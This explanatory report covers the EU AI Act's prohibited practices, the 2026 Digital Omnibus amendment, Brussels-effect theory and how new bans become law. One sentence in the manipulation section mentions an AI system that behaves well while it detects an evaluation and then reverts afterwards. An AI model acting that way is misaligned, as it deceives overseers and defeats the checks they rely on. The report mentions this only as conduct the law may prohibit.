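# Adding prohibited practices to the EU AI Act, and whether an EU ban could stand in for a global moratorium

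## What an EU ban is and how it can change behaviour outside Europe

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. As an EU regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in all member states. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, which are uses and types of AI system that the EU bans, with a few exceptions. In July 2026 the EU's legislators added to that list for the first time, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose short title is the Digital Omnibus on AI.

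An EU ban covers one region, and the EU can pass it without the agreement of anyone outside Europe. A worldwide moratorium, meaning a halt everywhere for a limited time or until stated conditions are met, would need the agreement of every government whose companies or laboratories could otherwise carry on, and a way to hold them all to it. EU rules have changed what companies and legislatures do elsewhere, which raises the question of whether an EU ban could stand in for a moratorium. The question matters most for a proposal that the EU prohibit the creation of AI systems that might be conscious, but much of the answer depends on what the ban forbids and how companies respond to it, rather than on anything specific to consciousness.

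### The Act's categories and its reach

The Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes the four risk levels in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final law kept them. Most AI systems face no new duties. At the next level, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or with realistic fake images made by AI. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, may go on sale only if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. The highest level consists of prohibited practices. After the 2021 proposal, lawmakers also added rules to the Act for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which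 other companies build their products.

Most entries in Article 5 forbid three acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, an online edition of the Act, defines placing on the market as first making a system available on the EU market. It defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use to a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its own work) or for the provider's own use in the EU. Building a system is not among the three acts. The 2026 amendment makes this explicit for the ban it added, which "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" in question. So most of Article 5 does not appear to forbid a developer from training a system of a prohibited type in Europe, as long as the developer never supplies or uses it there. The Act also has separate exemptions, including one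 for scientific research.

The Act does apply to companies outside Europe. According to *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision on territory, it covers any provider (the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name) that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers in the EU, as well as providers and deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the EU. A company in India that uses AI to score job applicants for a German employer therefore has to obey the Act, even though its servers and staff are all in India.

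The AI Act's scope is narrower than that of EU data protection law, the standard example of a European rule with worldwide consequences, which applies to any organisation that offers goods or services to people in Europe or monitors what they do. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this difference would slightly weaken the AI Act's influence abroad. They also noted that the draft did not cover exports from the EU. The Act places no duties on a Californian company that serves only Americans, or on a Chinese ministry that uses a Chinese system on Chinese citizens. An EU ban could change what they do only by some means other than legal obligation.

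### Bradford's five conditions

The usual explanation for how an EU ban could change behaviour elsewhere is the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through markets or imitation. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named it in a 2012 paper. *The Brussels Effect* argues that the EU can regulate global markets alone and that other states and international institutions can do little to stop it. A foreign company changes its product because it wants European customers, then finds it simpler or cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere, so the EU doesn't need to persuade or threaten anyone.

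This happens only under certain conditions, and *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five. One is market size, which depends on how much a company sells in the EU relative to its sales at home and in third countries, weighed against the cost of adapting. The EU's rules on recycling old cars and on the toxic metals in them had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with many European customers adapted.

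A jurisdiction with a large market also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them or exclude those companies from the market. When Bradford wrote, China had an economy of over $8 trillion but, in her view, still lacked the institutions to set rules for the world. The rules must also be the strictest anywhere, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. The United States set the strictest rules on consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s, when the EU began to overtake it. A ban satisfies this condition almost by definition, because no rule on a product is stricter than keeping it off the market.

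The fourth condition is that the rule has an inelastic target, which Bradford defines as one that cannot move away. Consumers are inelastic because Europeans will not emigrate to buy a different brand of chemical cleaner, so companies that want to sell to them must follow European rules. Capital is elastic, so an EU tax on financial transactions could push trading to other financial centres. An AI ban could have either kind of target. A ban on sales to Europeans would target consumers, who stay put, while a ban on research would target laboratories, which can relocate. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that research would probably leave the EU if the AI Act came to restrict research and development rather than products.

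These four conditions only let the EU impose its rule on foreign companies that deal with Europe. For the rule to spread further, a company's conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot sensibly do one thing in Europe and another elsewhere. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, credits this condition with "the most analytical work" in the theory. The reason can be legal, because two global companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so a European veto ends the merger. It can be technical, as when a company cannot separate the parts of its software by country. Most often it is economic, because one production line costs less than two. Companies may also choose a single standard to keep their brand uniform, or to avoid suggesting that customers elsewhere matter less than Europeans.

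For an EU rule to spread abroad, there must be companies that sell both inside and outside the EU, a condition that Siegmann and Anderljung add and Bradford leaves mostly implicit. EU chemicals regulation spread widely because the chemical industry is global, while EU rules for the metal industry did not spread because most metal firms sell regionally. The AI industry as a whole looks more like the chemical industry, and Siegmann and Anderljung estimate from 2021 figures that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world market. But many of the uses that the Act regulates most heavily are by police forces, courts and border agencies, which tend to buy from domestic suppliers and have no foreign customers.

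Bradford claims that when all the conditions hold, standards converge on the stricter regulator's rule even if two great powers disagree about it. This is the best reason to think that an EU ban might replace a moratorium, because a ban would not need an agreement that rival governments may never reach. Bradford is doubtful about treaties because they are hard to conclude when states disagree on the benefits, and nothing guarantees that governments will carry them out.

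### Companies that follow and countries that copy

In the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow an EU rule outside the EU although no law there requires it. Cookie consent requests, which internet users see all over the world, are one result. In the de jure effect, other countries adopt laws modelled on the EU's. Bradford's early work argues that the de facto effect leads to the de jure one, because exporters that have already paid to meet the European standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors. By 2021 she gave more weight to other causes. EU rules are detailed, they exist in many languages, and a government with few specialists of its own can adopt them largely as written.

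A resemblance between two laws is weak evidence of a de jure effect, because EU and Brazilian legislators, for example, may independently choose the same remedy for the same problem. As Siegmann and Anderljung point out, the EU's action must have played some causal part. Dates help to establish this, because the EU must have acted first. Explicit borrowings and statements by the people who drafted the other law also help.

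The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf thinks that even the two-way division hides too much. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four effects:

- extraterritorial application, where the EU law itself binds companies outside the EU for actions with effects inside it;
- emulation, where foreign legislatures copy the law;
- corporate adoption, where companies extend the EU rule to their worldwide business of their own accord;
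- adoption in international agreements and technical standards, which national laws may then put into practice.

Of the four, only corporate adoption is Bradford's de facto effect. Greenleaf treats the other three as legal effects, and argues that EU data protection law is known for its worldwide influence because other countries enacted similar laws, although that influence is often cited as proof of Bradford's theory.

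The four mechanisms differ greatly in how well they could replace a moratorium. Extraterritorial application protects people in the EU but leaves the activity untouched elsewhere, so a European regulator's fine on an American company is easily mistaken for global influence. Corporate adoption can reach many countries at once, but a company that adopted a rule voluntarily can drop it when it no longer makes business sense. Emulation is firmer because it gives the rule a local regulator and local penalties, although it happens one country at a time. International agreements could cover the most countries, but they require the consent of other governments, which the EU route was attractive for avoiding.

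### Leave, split or comply everywhere

The de facto effect depends on what each company decides. When the EU restricts a product, a company that sells it in several regions can stop selling it in the EU, sell a different version there (for example, by blocking a feature by location), or sell the EU version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung call the second option differentiation. They treat the choice as a comparison of profits, and a simplified form of their comparison needs four quantities.

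Let A be the profit the company makes outside the EU with its original product. E is the profit it can make inside the EU with a version that obeys the rule, after paying for the changes. D is the cost of keeping two versions: a second line of engineering, separate documentation, and a way to tell which customers are in the EU. L is the profit it would lose outside the EU by selling the EU version there too, because customers prefer the original or because compliance costs money for each extra customer. The company makes A if it leaves the EU, A + E − D if it keeps two versions, and A + E − L if it complies everywhere.

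The company therefore stays in the EU if E is larger than the smaller of D and L. If it stays, it complies everywhere when L is smaller than D, and splits its product when D is smaller. The table applies these rules to a company with a profit of €400 million outside the EU. All the figures are invented and are in millions of euros over the life of the product.

| Invented case | E | D | L | Leave | Two versions | Comply everywhere |
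|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule requires retraining the model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 400 | 430 | **450** |
| The rule requires switching off one feature | 60 | 2 | 10 | 400 | **458** | 450 |
| The company has few EU customers | 5 | 30 | 10 | **400** | 375 | 395 |
| The banned feature is the whole product | 0 | none possible | 400 | **400** | none possible | 0 |

In the first case, the Brussels effect occurs because the change goes so deep into the product that a second version would be expensive, and foreign customers do not mind the European one much. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for versions that split at data collection or training, which loses the company economies of scale in every later stage. In the second case, the EU market and the foreign customers are the same, but the effect disappears because the company can switch off the feature for Europeans at almost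 no cost. Tesla did this when rules changed in Europe, restricting its driver-assistance software there through an update and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. The American car makers are the third case.

Complying can also raise a company's earnings abroad, in which case L is not a loss. This may happen where buyers take the EU's CE mark, the label for products that meet its safety rules, as a sign of quality, as they do in Australia and New Zealand. When D and L are both close to zero, the model predicts very little, which may be why good analysts disagree about the simplest rule in the Act, that chatbots must disclose that they are machines. In the 2022 Brookings analysis *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected websites worldwide to make this disclosure, since nobody would bother to build a separate chatbot for Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure,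 because showing the notice only to European visitors is just as easy.

The last row differs from the other three because the banned feature is the whole product. No lawful version exists to sell in the EU, so E is zero whatever the company does, and complying everywhere would mean closing the business. The company's best choice is to give up its European sales and keep the rest, even if Europe was its largest market. Suppose it used to make €1 billion in the EU and €400 million elsewhere. It loses the €1 billion either way, and stopping sales in other countries would not recover any of it. Complying with an ordinary rule gives a company access to European customers. Because complying with a ban on the whole product does not, the size of the EU market, Bradford's first condition, no longer affects the decision.

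Market size still matters in one way, because losing European sales can make a product unprofitable to develop in the first place. Suppose a system would cost €450 million to develop and would earn €100 million in Europe and €400 million elsewhere. It would be profitable without the ban, but with the ban the remaining €400 million would not cover the cost, so the system would not be developed for any market. This effect is limited to projects that were already close to unprofitable, since Europe makes up only about a fifth of the market. It also doesn't apply to a government programme or university laboratory that never counted on sales.

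### The forecast for the bans

Siegmann and Anderljung reached the same conclusion about Article 5 in August 2022, when it was still a draft. They expected EU rules on high-risk systems, especially medical devices, to change products worldwide. But they predicted that most of the bans would have no de facto effect outside the EU, because companies "would simply not offer prohibited products on the EU market". Engler also expected the bans' effects to be mostly confined to the EU.

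They allowed for two exceptions but considered each unlikely. Some products fall under a ban only because of a feature their makers can change. The draft prohibited AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways, and on a broad reading this might have covered the systems that choose what users see on social media. A platform would redesign its system to avoid the ban rather than close in Europe, and if the redesign went deep enough, it would use the new system everywhere. Such a ban works like an ordinary product rule, so the company belongs in the first or second row of the table. Which row applies depends partly on Engler's distinction between platforms and local software. A network such as LinkedIn, whose models learn from all its users together, is hard to divide by region, while a developer that builds a separate hiring model for each client can easily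 follow the EU's rules for European clients alone.

The other exception depends on public opinion. If an EU ban persuades people elsewhere that a practice is shameful, selling it there damages a company's reputation and makes foreign sales less profitable. Siegmann and Anderljung had in mind the bans on social scoring (rating citizens on their conduct) and on live facial recognition by the police. They pointed out that Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had all announced in 2020 that they would not sell facial recognition to American police forces, though Microsoft left open the possibility of doing so if Congress passed a suitable law. The announcements show that companies will turn down this kind of business when opinion is against it, but they came a year before the Commission proposed a ban, so they can't show that an EU ban produces such opinion.

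They thought imitation by legislatures was the more likely route. Because people in many democracies worry about what their governments might do with AI, the two saw a "decent chance" that other countries, particularly liberal democracies, would prohibit some of the same systems. They were not confident of this, and in their summary table they rated the de jure effect of every ban as unclear and dependent on how far the EU manages to export its way of describing the problem. They expected that China, which has often copied European rules for companies, would be unlikely to copy limits on the state, which is what the bans on social scoring and police facial recognition mainly were. In the United States, they thought individual states were much more likely to follow than Congress.

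The calculation in the last row does not apply to legislatures, which can copy a ban on an entire product as easily as any other rule. Emulation is therefore the most promising of Greenleaf's four effects for such a ban. But relying on emulation gives up much of what made the EU route attractive, because each parliament must agree to copy the ban, including those of the countries where the leading AI companies are based. Bradford's mechanism works without anyone's consent.

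Later work has made this look harder. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the AI Act will set a world standard, and expects regulators to watch one another and borrow selectively, with the EU as one source among several. One reason is that the Act is mostly procedural and leaves much open, though this is less true of Article 5 than of the rest. Crum's political reasons apply fully to Article 5. Under Donald Trump the American government has sided with its technology companies against EU digital rules, and the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek seems to have reduced China's interest in regulating jointly with others. Crum, writing a year after the Act entered into force, thought it too early to judge by results.

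Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about a shorter list of bans than the one now in force, before any company had to comply. Their prediction is still specific enough to test. It would be weakened if companies that faced an EU ban on a whole product also withdrew it from countries that still allow it, or if legislatures elsewhere ignored the bans while companies applied them outside the EU. Both can be checked against events since 2022 and the longer history of EU bans on goods unrelated to AI.

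## The eight original bans and how they were chosen

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, Article 5(1) banned eight practices, lettered (a) to (h). The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two more bans, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. Each of the original bans applies only if several conditions are all met, so most are narrower than their usual names suggest.

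The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the fullest explanation of the bans' limits. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 5 means. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

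### Manipulation and exploitation

Point (a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Nobody has to intend either result. The European Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage exercise that pushes some users to train without rest or water. If heart attacks are a foreseeable result and the provider has taken no precautions, the ban applies. It may also apply to a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends and then returns to its old behaviour, if significant harm is likely.

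The harm condition excludes many practices from the ban. A chatbot may use subliminal cues to help smokers quit, because a few uncomfortable weeks do not amount to significant harm. The ban also does not cover ordinary advertising or open persuasion that gives people accurate information. It usually does not cover a chatbot's accidental falsehoods either, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed.

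Point (b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It has the same harm condition as point (a), but the technique can be open and need not impair an informed decision. The European Commission gives the examples of a toy that gives children virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that aims advertisements for predatory loans at desperate people in poor postcodes. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability, since anyone can be lonely, though a system that exploits it may fall under point (a). A system that disadvantages poor people only because of skewed training data does not automatically break the ban, but a provider that knows about unlawful discrimination and the serious harm it is likely to cause, and does nothing, may well break it.

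A company can usually comply with both bans by changing its product. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against manipulation before release, so they can still sell a lawful version in Europe.

### Scoring people and predicting crime

Point (c), on social scoring, covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a city that withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. In another of its examples, which resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority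 profiles parents for fraud using low income and dual nationality, and drives many families into debt. The ban also applies to companies, such as an insurer that sets life insurance premiums using unrelated data on customers' spending.

Many common kinds of scoring remain legal. A lender may rate borrowers on their income and debts, and a car insurer may charge more if a device in the car records speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate. When an authority investigates, the provider and deployer must show that the scoring is legitimate.

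Point (d) bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. This rules out a system that flags likely terrorists by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, and probably also one that rates a child as a future offender because a sibling has a high score.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts, for instance when two robbery suspects have discussed buying weapons in online chat groups. Judges may use risk tools when deciding on pre-trial detention. The ban does not cover maps of where burglaries are likely, predictions about companies or predictions of minor administrative offences. The European Commission tries to prevent evasion by requiring that any information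 beyond the profile be "real, substantial and meaningful", but how much is enough will depend on the case.

### Biometric systems

The last four bans mostly concern biometric data, which comes from people's bodies or the way they move. Point (e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping", the indiscriminate collection of faces from websites or CCTV recordings. The European Commission's example is an unnamed company whose methods match those of Clearview AI, an American firm. The ban doesn't cover searches for a particular person, because they are targeted. It also doesn't cover scraping voices, or collecting faces to train an image generator that invents people. Databases built before February 2025 are exempt unless their owners expand them by untargeted scraping. In the Commission's view, data protection law already made this kind of scraping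 unlawful, so point (e) largely repeats an older prohibition with higher fines.

Point (f) bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data, based on a definition elsewhere in the Act. Software may therefore infer anger from the words of an employee's email but not from the employee's typing rhythm. Counting a newsreader's smiles is also allowed, because the system does not infer how the newsreader feels. Pain and tiredness are physical states rather than emotions, so an employer may monitor drivers for fatigue.

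Companies can still sell the underlying product under this ban. A company that sells a general emotion recognition tool may not know which customers use it in an office, so the Commission expects the company to forbid such use in its terms and to act if it learns of a breach. A foreign supplier can do that for its European customers without changing the software.

Point (g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, philosophical convictions, political views, sexual orientation or sex life, or whether the person belongs to a trade union. The list does not include age, so the ban does not cover software that estimates a customer's age from a photograph. Point (g) also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including for police work.

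Point (h) bans police from using live biometric identification in places open to the public, for example through cameras that compare every face in a square with a watchlist. There are three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. The third exception lets them look for suspects in listed offences that carry, in the words of the European Union's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, a maximum sentence of "at least four years". Each use normally needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and a country must pass its own law before its police can rely on any of the exceptions.

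Point (h) is the only one of the eight bans that covers use alone. Manufacturers can still sell live facial recognition in the EU, and private buyers can still use it for their own purposes if they comply with data protection law and the rules for high-risk systems. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's presentation to member state representatives, gave the example of the Danish football club Brøndby IF, which has scanned faces outside its stadium since 2019 to identify people it has banned. Police may also search recorded footage after an event, as they did after the G20 summit in Hamburg.

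### From four bans to eight

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had four bans. Gross described them as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation". Three had no exceptions but were narrowly defined. The manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques, and only if someone intended to distort behaviour. The scoring ban covered only public authorities and those acting for them. The fourth banned live identification by police. The Commission left emotion recognition and biometric categorisation legal, but required that people be told about the system and, for some uses, applied the stricter rules for high-risk systems.

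The EU's data protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now pressed for more bans. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits them with an important role in protecting fundamental rights as the law took shape. In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly asked for bans on most emotion recognition and on sorting people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation.

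The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022. It extended the scoring ban to companies and the vulnerability ban to people's social or economic situation, but kept the police exceptions. Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, voting 499 to 28 for a list that included every practice in the table below. Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks.

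| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques used with intent | Also manipulative and deceptive techniques, with or without intent | Close to Parliament's text |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Age and disability | Also social or economic situation and personality traits | Age, disability, and social or economic situation |
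| Social scoring | Public authorities | Everyone | Everyone |
| Predicting crime | No ban | Profiling, including by location or past offences | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Workplaces, education, police and borders | Workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban | A long list of sensitive traits | A shorter list, with an exception for datasets |
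| Live identification in public | Police, with three exceptions | Everyone, with no exceptions | Police, with three exceptions |
| Identification from recorded footage | No ban | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | No ban, but high-risk rules |

Parliament got four of its five new subjects onto the list of bans, all except identification from recorded footage, but lost most of the restrictions it wanted on the police. It won tighter limits on the exception that lets police use live identification to find suspects. The 2021 proposal, as Gross set it out, allowed this for any offence covered by the European arrest warrant with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final Act has a shorter list of offences and raises the threshold to four years.

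### Why offices and schools but not borders

Emotion recognition best shows what got a practice onto the list, because negotiators accepted one part of Parliament's proposed ban on it and rejected another. The European Commission gives two reasons for the part they accepted, both taken from the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles). The first is that the technology has a weak scientific basis, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does not always express them in the same way. The second is that it is especially harmful where one side has power over the other, as employers have over workers and schools over pupils.

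Both reasons apply just as well to a border guard who questions an asylum seeker. The cultural differences are likely to be larger there, and the asylum seeker has less power than most employees. Yet the final Act allows police and border guards to use emotion recognition, which it classifies as high-risk. The possible benefit to public security is a weak reason to treat them differently if the technology cannot reliably read emotions.

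A better explanation is who stood to lose from each ban. Police and border forces belong to the governments that sit in the Council, which had to approve the Act. Employers and schools had no such veto. The rest of the table fits this explanation. The bans that affect police most, on predicting crime and on live identification, have the widest gaps. The ban on scraping faces passed almost intact, and data protection law already restricted that practice. So banning a practice took more than a strong argument that it violates fundamental rights. It also helped if no government wanted to keep using it.

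### Military, research and testing exemptions

Some activities fall outside all eight bans because the Act does not apply to them at all. The broadest exemption is for systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The 2021 proposal exempted only military systems, and the Council pressed for the wider wording. The European Commission explains that the exemption depends on the purpose of the use, not on the organisation. An intelligence agency may use live facial recognition to gather intelligence, and so may a private contractor working for it. If the police then use the same system to look for a thief, the Act applies. It also applies from the start to a system that a company markets for both national security and police work.

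The second exemption covers systems and models built and deployed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university may therefore build an AI that influences people subliminally in order to study how they respond, although point (a) would forbid the same system as a harmful consumer product. The exemption still applies once researchers start using the system, as long as science remains its only purpose.

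A separate exemption covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a system goes on the market or into service. This one is more useful to companies because the work can have a commercial aim. A developer may experiment with manipulative features in the laboratory, and the Act applies only when the developer releases the product or puts it to use. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In the European Commission's example, a town that wants to try out facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival must follow either the Act's ordinary rules or its special regime for such tests.

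The original proposal was more cautious about research. According to Gross, its recitals protected research on manipulative systems only if the work did not expose people to harm from contact with the system and met recognised ethical standards. The exemptions themselves in the final Act do not include the condition about harm, although researchers must still follow ethical standards and other EU law, including data protection law.

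People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons also have no duties as deployers, though criminal activity does not count as personal. The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules but not from Article 5, so a developer who releases a prohibited system free of charge still breaks the ban.

### Fines, dates and enforcement

A company that breaks one of the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2021 proposal had set the limits at €30 million and 6%. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €100 billion in annual sales could owe up to €7 billion, even if most of those sales were outside Europe. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. According to the European Commission, each country decides whether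 its public authorities can be fined, which weakens the bans aimed mainly at police. EU institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce the bans. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If a case affects several countries and their authorities disagree, the Commission can decide whether the practice falls under Article 5. Gross pointed out in 2021 that people affected by a banned practice may also be able to rely on the ban directly in a national court, without waiting for an authority to act.

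The bans took effect well before this system was ready. They have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's provisions on fines since 2 August 2025, but the rules that give authorities the power to enforce the bans took effect only on 2 August 2026. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found in May 2026 that they were still doing so.

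As of December 2026, the full enforcement procedure has existed for only four months. That is too short for a disputed fine to reach the Court of Justice through the national courts, so the limits of the eight bans still depend mainly on the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

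## How the list is reviewed and who can change it

The legislators who agreed on the eight bans expected the list to need updating. Article 112 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend Article 5 or Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The Commission must send its findings to Parliament and the Council, but it has to propose changes only "if necessary", and it decides for itself whether they are.

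The annual reviews continue for as long as the Commission holds its powers under Article 97 to adopt delegated acts, which are measures by which the Commission alone changes non-essential parts of a law. Under the wording the European Union adopted in 2026, the powers over Annex III last five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke the powers at any time. If neither opposes the renewal or revokes the powers, the reviews will continue past August 2029. Tying the reviews to these powers is odd, because the Commission cannot use them to change Article 5.

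### Delegated acts for Annex III, legislation for Article 5

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a high-risk use to Annex III by delegated act. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, such as employment, education or migration, and must pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. Adding a new area requires legislation, and the Commission does not have to report on whether one is needed until August 2028.

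Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither institution objects, the act takes effect, so a use can become high-risk without a vote in either.

Article 5 has no such shortcut. The European Commission accepts that only legislation can change it, and the EU treaties would probably rule out anything quicker, because they let legislators delegate only the non-essential parts of a law. In 2012 the Court of Justice held, in a case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, that legislators must make the political choices themselves, including decisions to interfere seriously with fundamental rights. Outlawing a technology is a political choice of this kind. The same rule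 would stop a future Commission from deleting an existing ban on its own.

Member states have little room to add bans of their own. The Act is meant to give AI systems one set of rules across the EU, so countries may restrict their development, sale or use only where the Act expressly allows it. It allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, and laws that protect workers better. A government that wants to outlaw some other type of AI system generally has to persuade the rest of the EU to ban it.

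### How a new ban becomes law

An amendment to Article 5 goes through the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's normal way of making law. With few exceptions, only the Commission can start this procedure. Parliament can request a proposal by a majority of its members (currently 361 of 720), the Council by a simple majority, and a million citizens from at least seven countries through a European citizens' initiative. The Commission may refuse any of these requests but must give reasons.

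After the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council each decide what to change and must then agree on a single text. Parliament adopts its first position by a majority of the votes cast. The Council needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block a law if more than 35% of the population lives in their countries. Germany, France and Italy together have well over that share, but they would still need a fourth country to block a law. The Council must be unanimous to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes, so the Commission keeps some influence over the text.

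Most laws pass at first reading, after negotiators from the three institutions settle the text in private meetings called trilogues. If they can't agree, the proposal goes to a second reading, where Parliament needs a majority of all its members to amend or reject the Council's version. The last stage is a conciliation committee, which normally has six weeks to find a compromise. The proposal fails if the committee can't agree on one.

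Legislators can partly get around the Commission's monopoly by adding a ban to a proposal that the Commission has made for other reasons. The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that lawmakers and governments were using the talks on the omnibus to push for a ban on sexual deepfakes. They later wrote that ban into the law. This only works when a suitable proposal is open. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal if amendments would defeat its purpose, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2015.

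The Omnibus became law quickly by EU standards. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (digitalGOV, a Portuguese government site, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review*, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, about eight months after the Commission proposed it, whereas the original Act took more than three years.

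### What Article 114 allows the EU to ban

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they contain no general power to ban harmful technology. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works better. Some of its restrictions on the police, including those on live biometric identification, rest on Article 16, which concerns data protection. A ban under Article 114 has to help the internal market, even if lawmakers care mainly about human rights.

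The Court of Justice enforced this requirement in 2000, when it annulled an EU ban on almost all tobacco advertising. Germany brought the case after other governments had outvoted it. The Court held that the treaty article, then numbered differently, gave the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law based on it had to be genuinely aimed at removing real or likely obstacles to trade, or appreciable distortions of competition. Differences between national laws and an abstract risk to trade were not enough. A ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines could have met this test, because magazines cross borders, but the EU's ban also covered posters, parasols and ashtrays, where it did nothing to help trade.

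Later judgments gave legislators more freedom. In 2004 the Court upheld the EU's ban on the sale of snus, a tobacco product that users place under the lip, because national laws on such products had begun to diverge. It accepted that public health could be a decisive reason for the ban, as long as the conditions for using the treaty article were also met. A ban can therefore count as a market measure even though it ends trade in the product.

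A 2019 judgment is especially helpful to anyone who wants to add bans to Article 5. The Court dismissed the Czech Republic's challenge to an EU ban on certain semi-automatic firearms, which legislators had added to an older directive on guns. It held that legislators may adapt a harmonised law to new circumstances, and it considered the amended directive as a whole instead of asking whether the new ban by itself helped trade. A new ban is therefore probably safer in court as an amendment to the AI Act than as a separate law.

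The existing bans fit this legal basis well because they mostly concern sale and use. The EU would find it harder to defend a ban on building a system that nobody intends to sell in Europe. The closest precedent is a 2002 judgment on cigarettes. The EU had set maximum tar levels and forbidden European factories to make stronger cigarettes for export. The Court upheld the export rule because the cigarettes might re-enter the EU illegally and undermine its limits. A ban on developing a type of AI would need a similar link to the European market.

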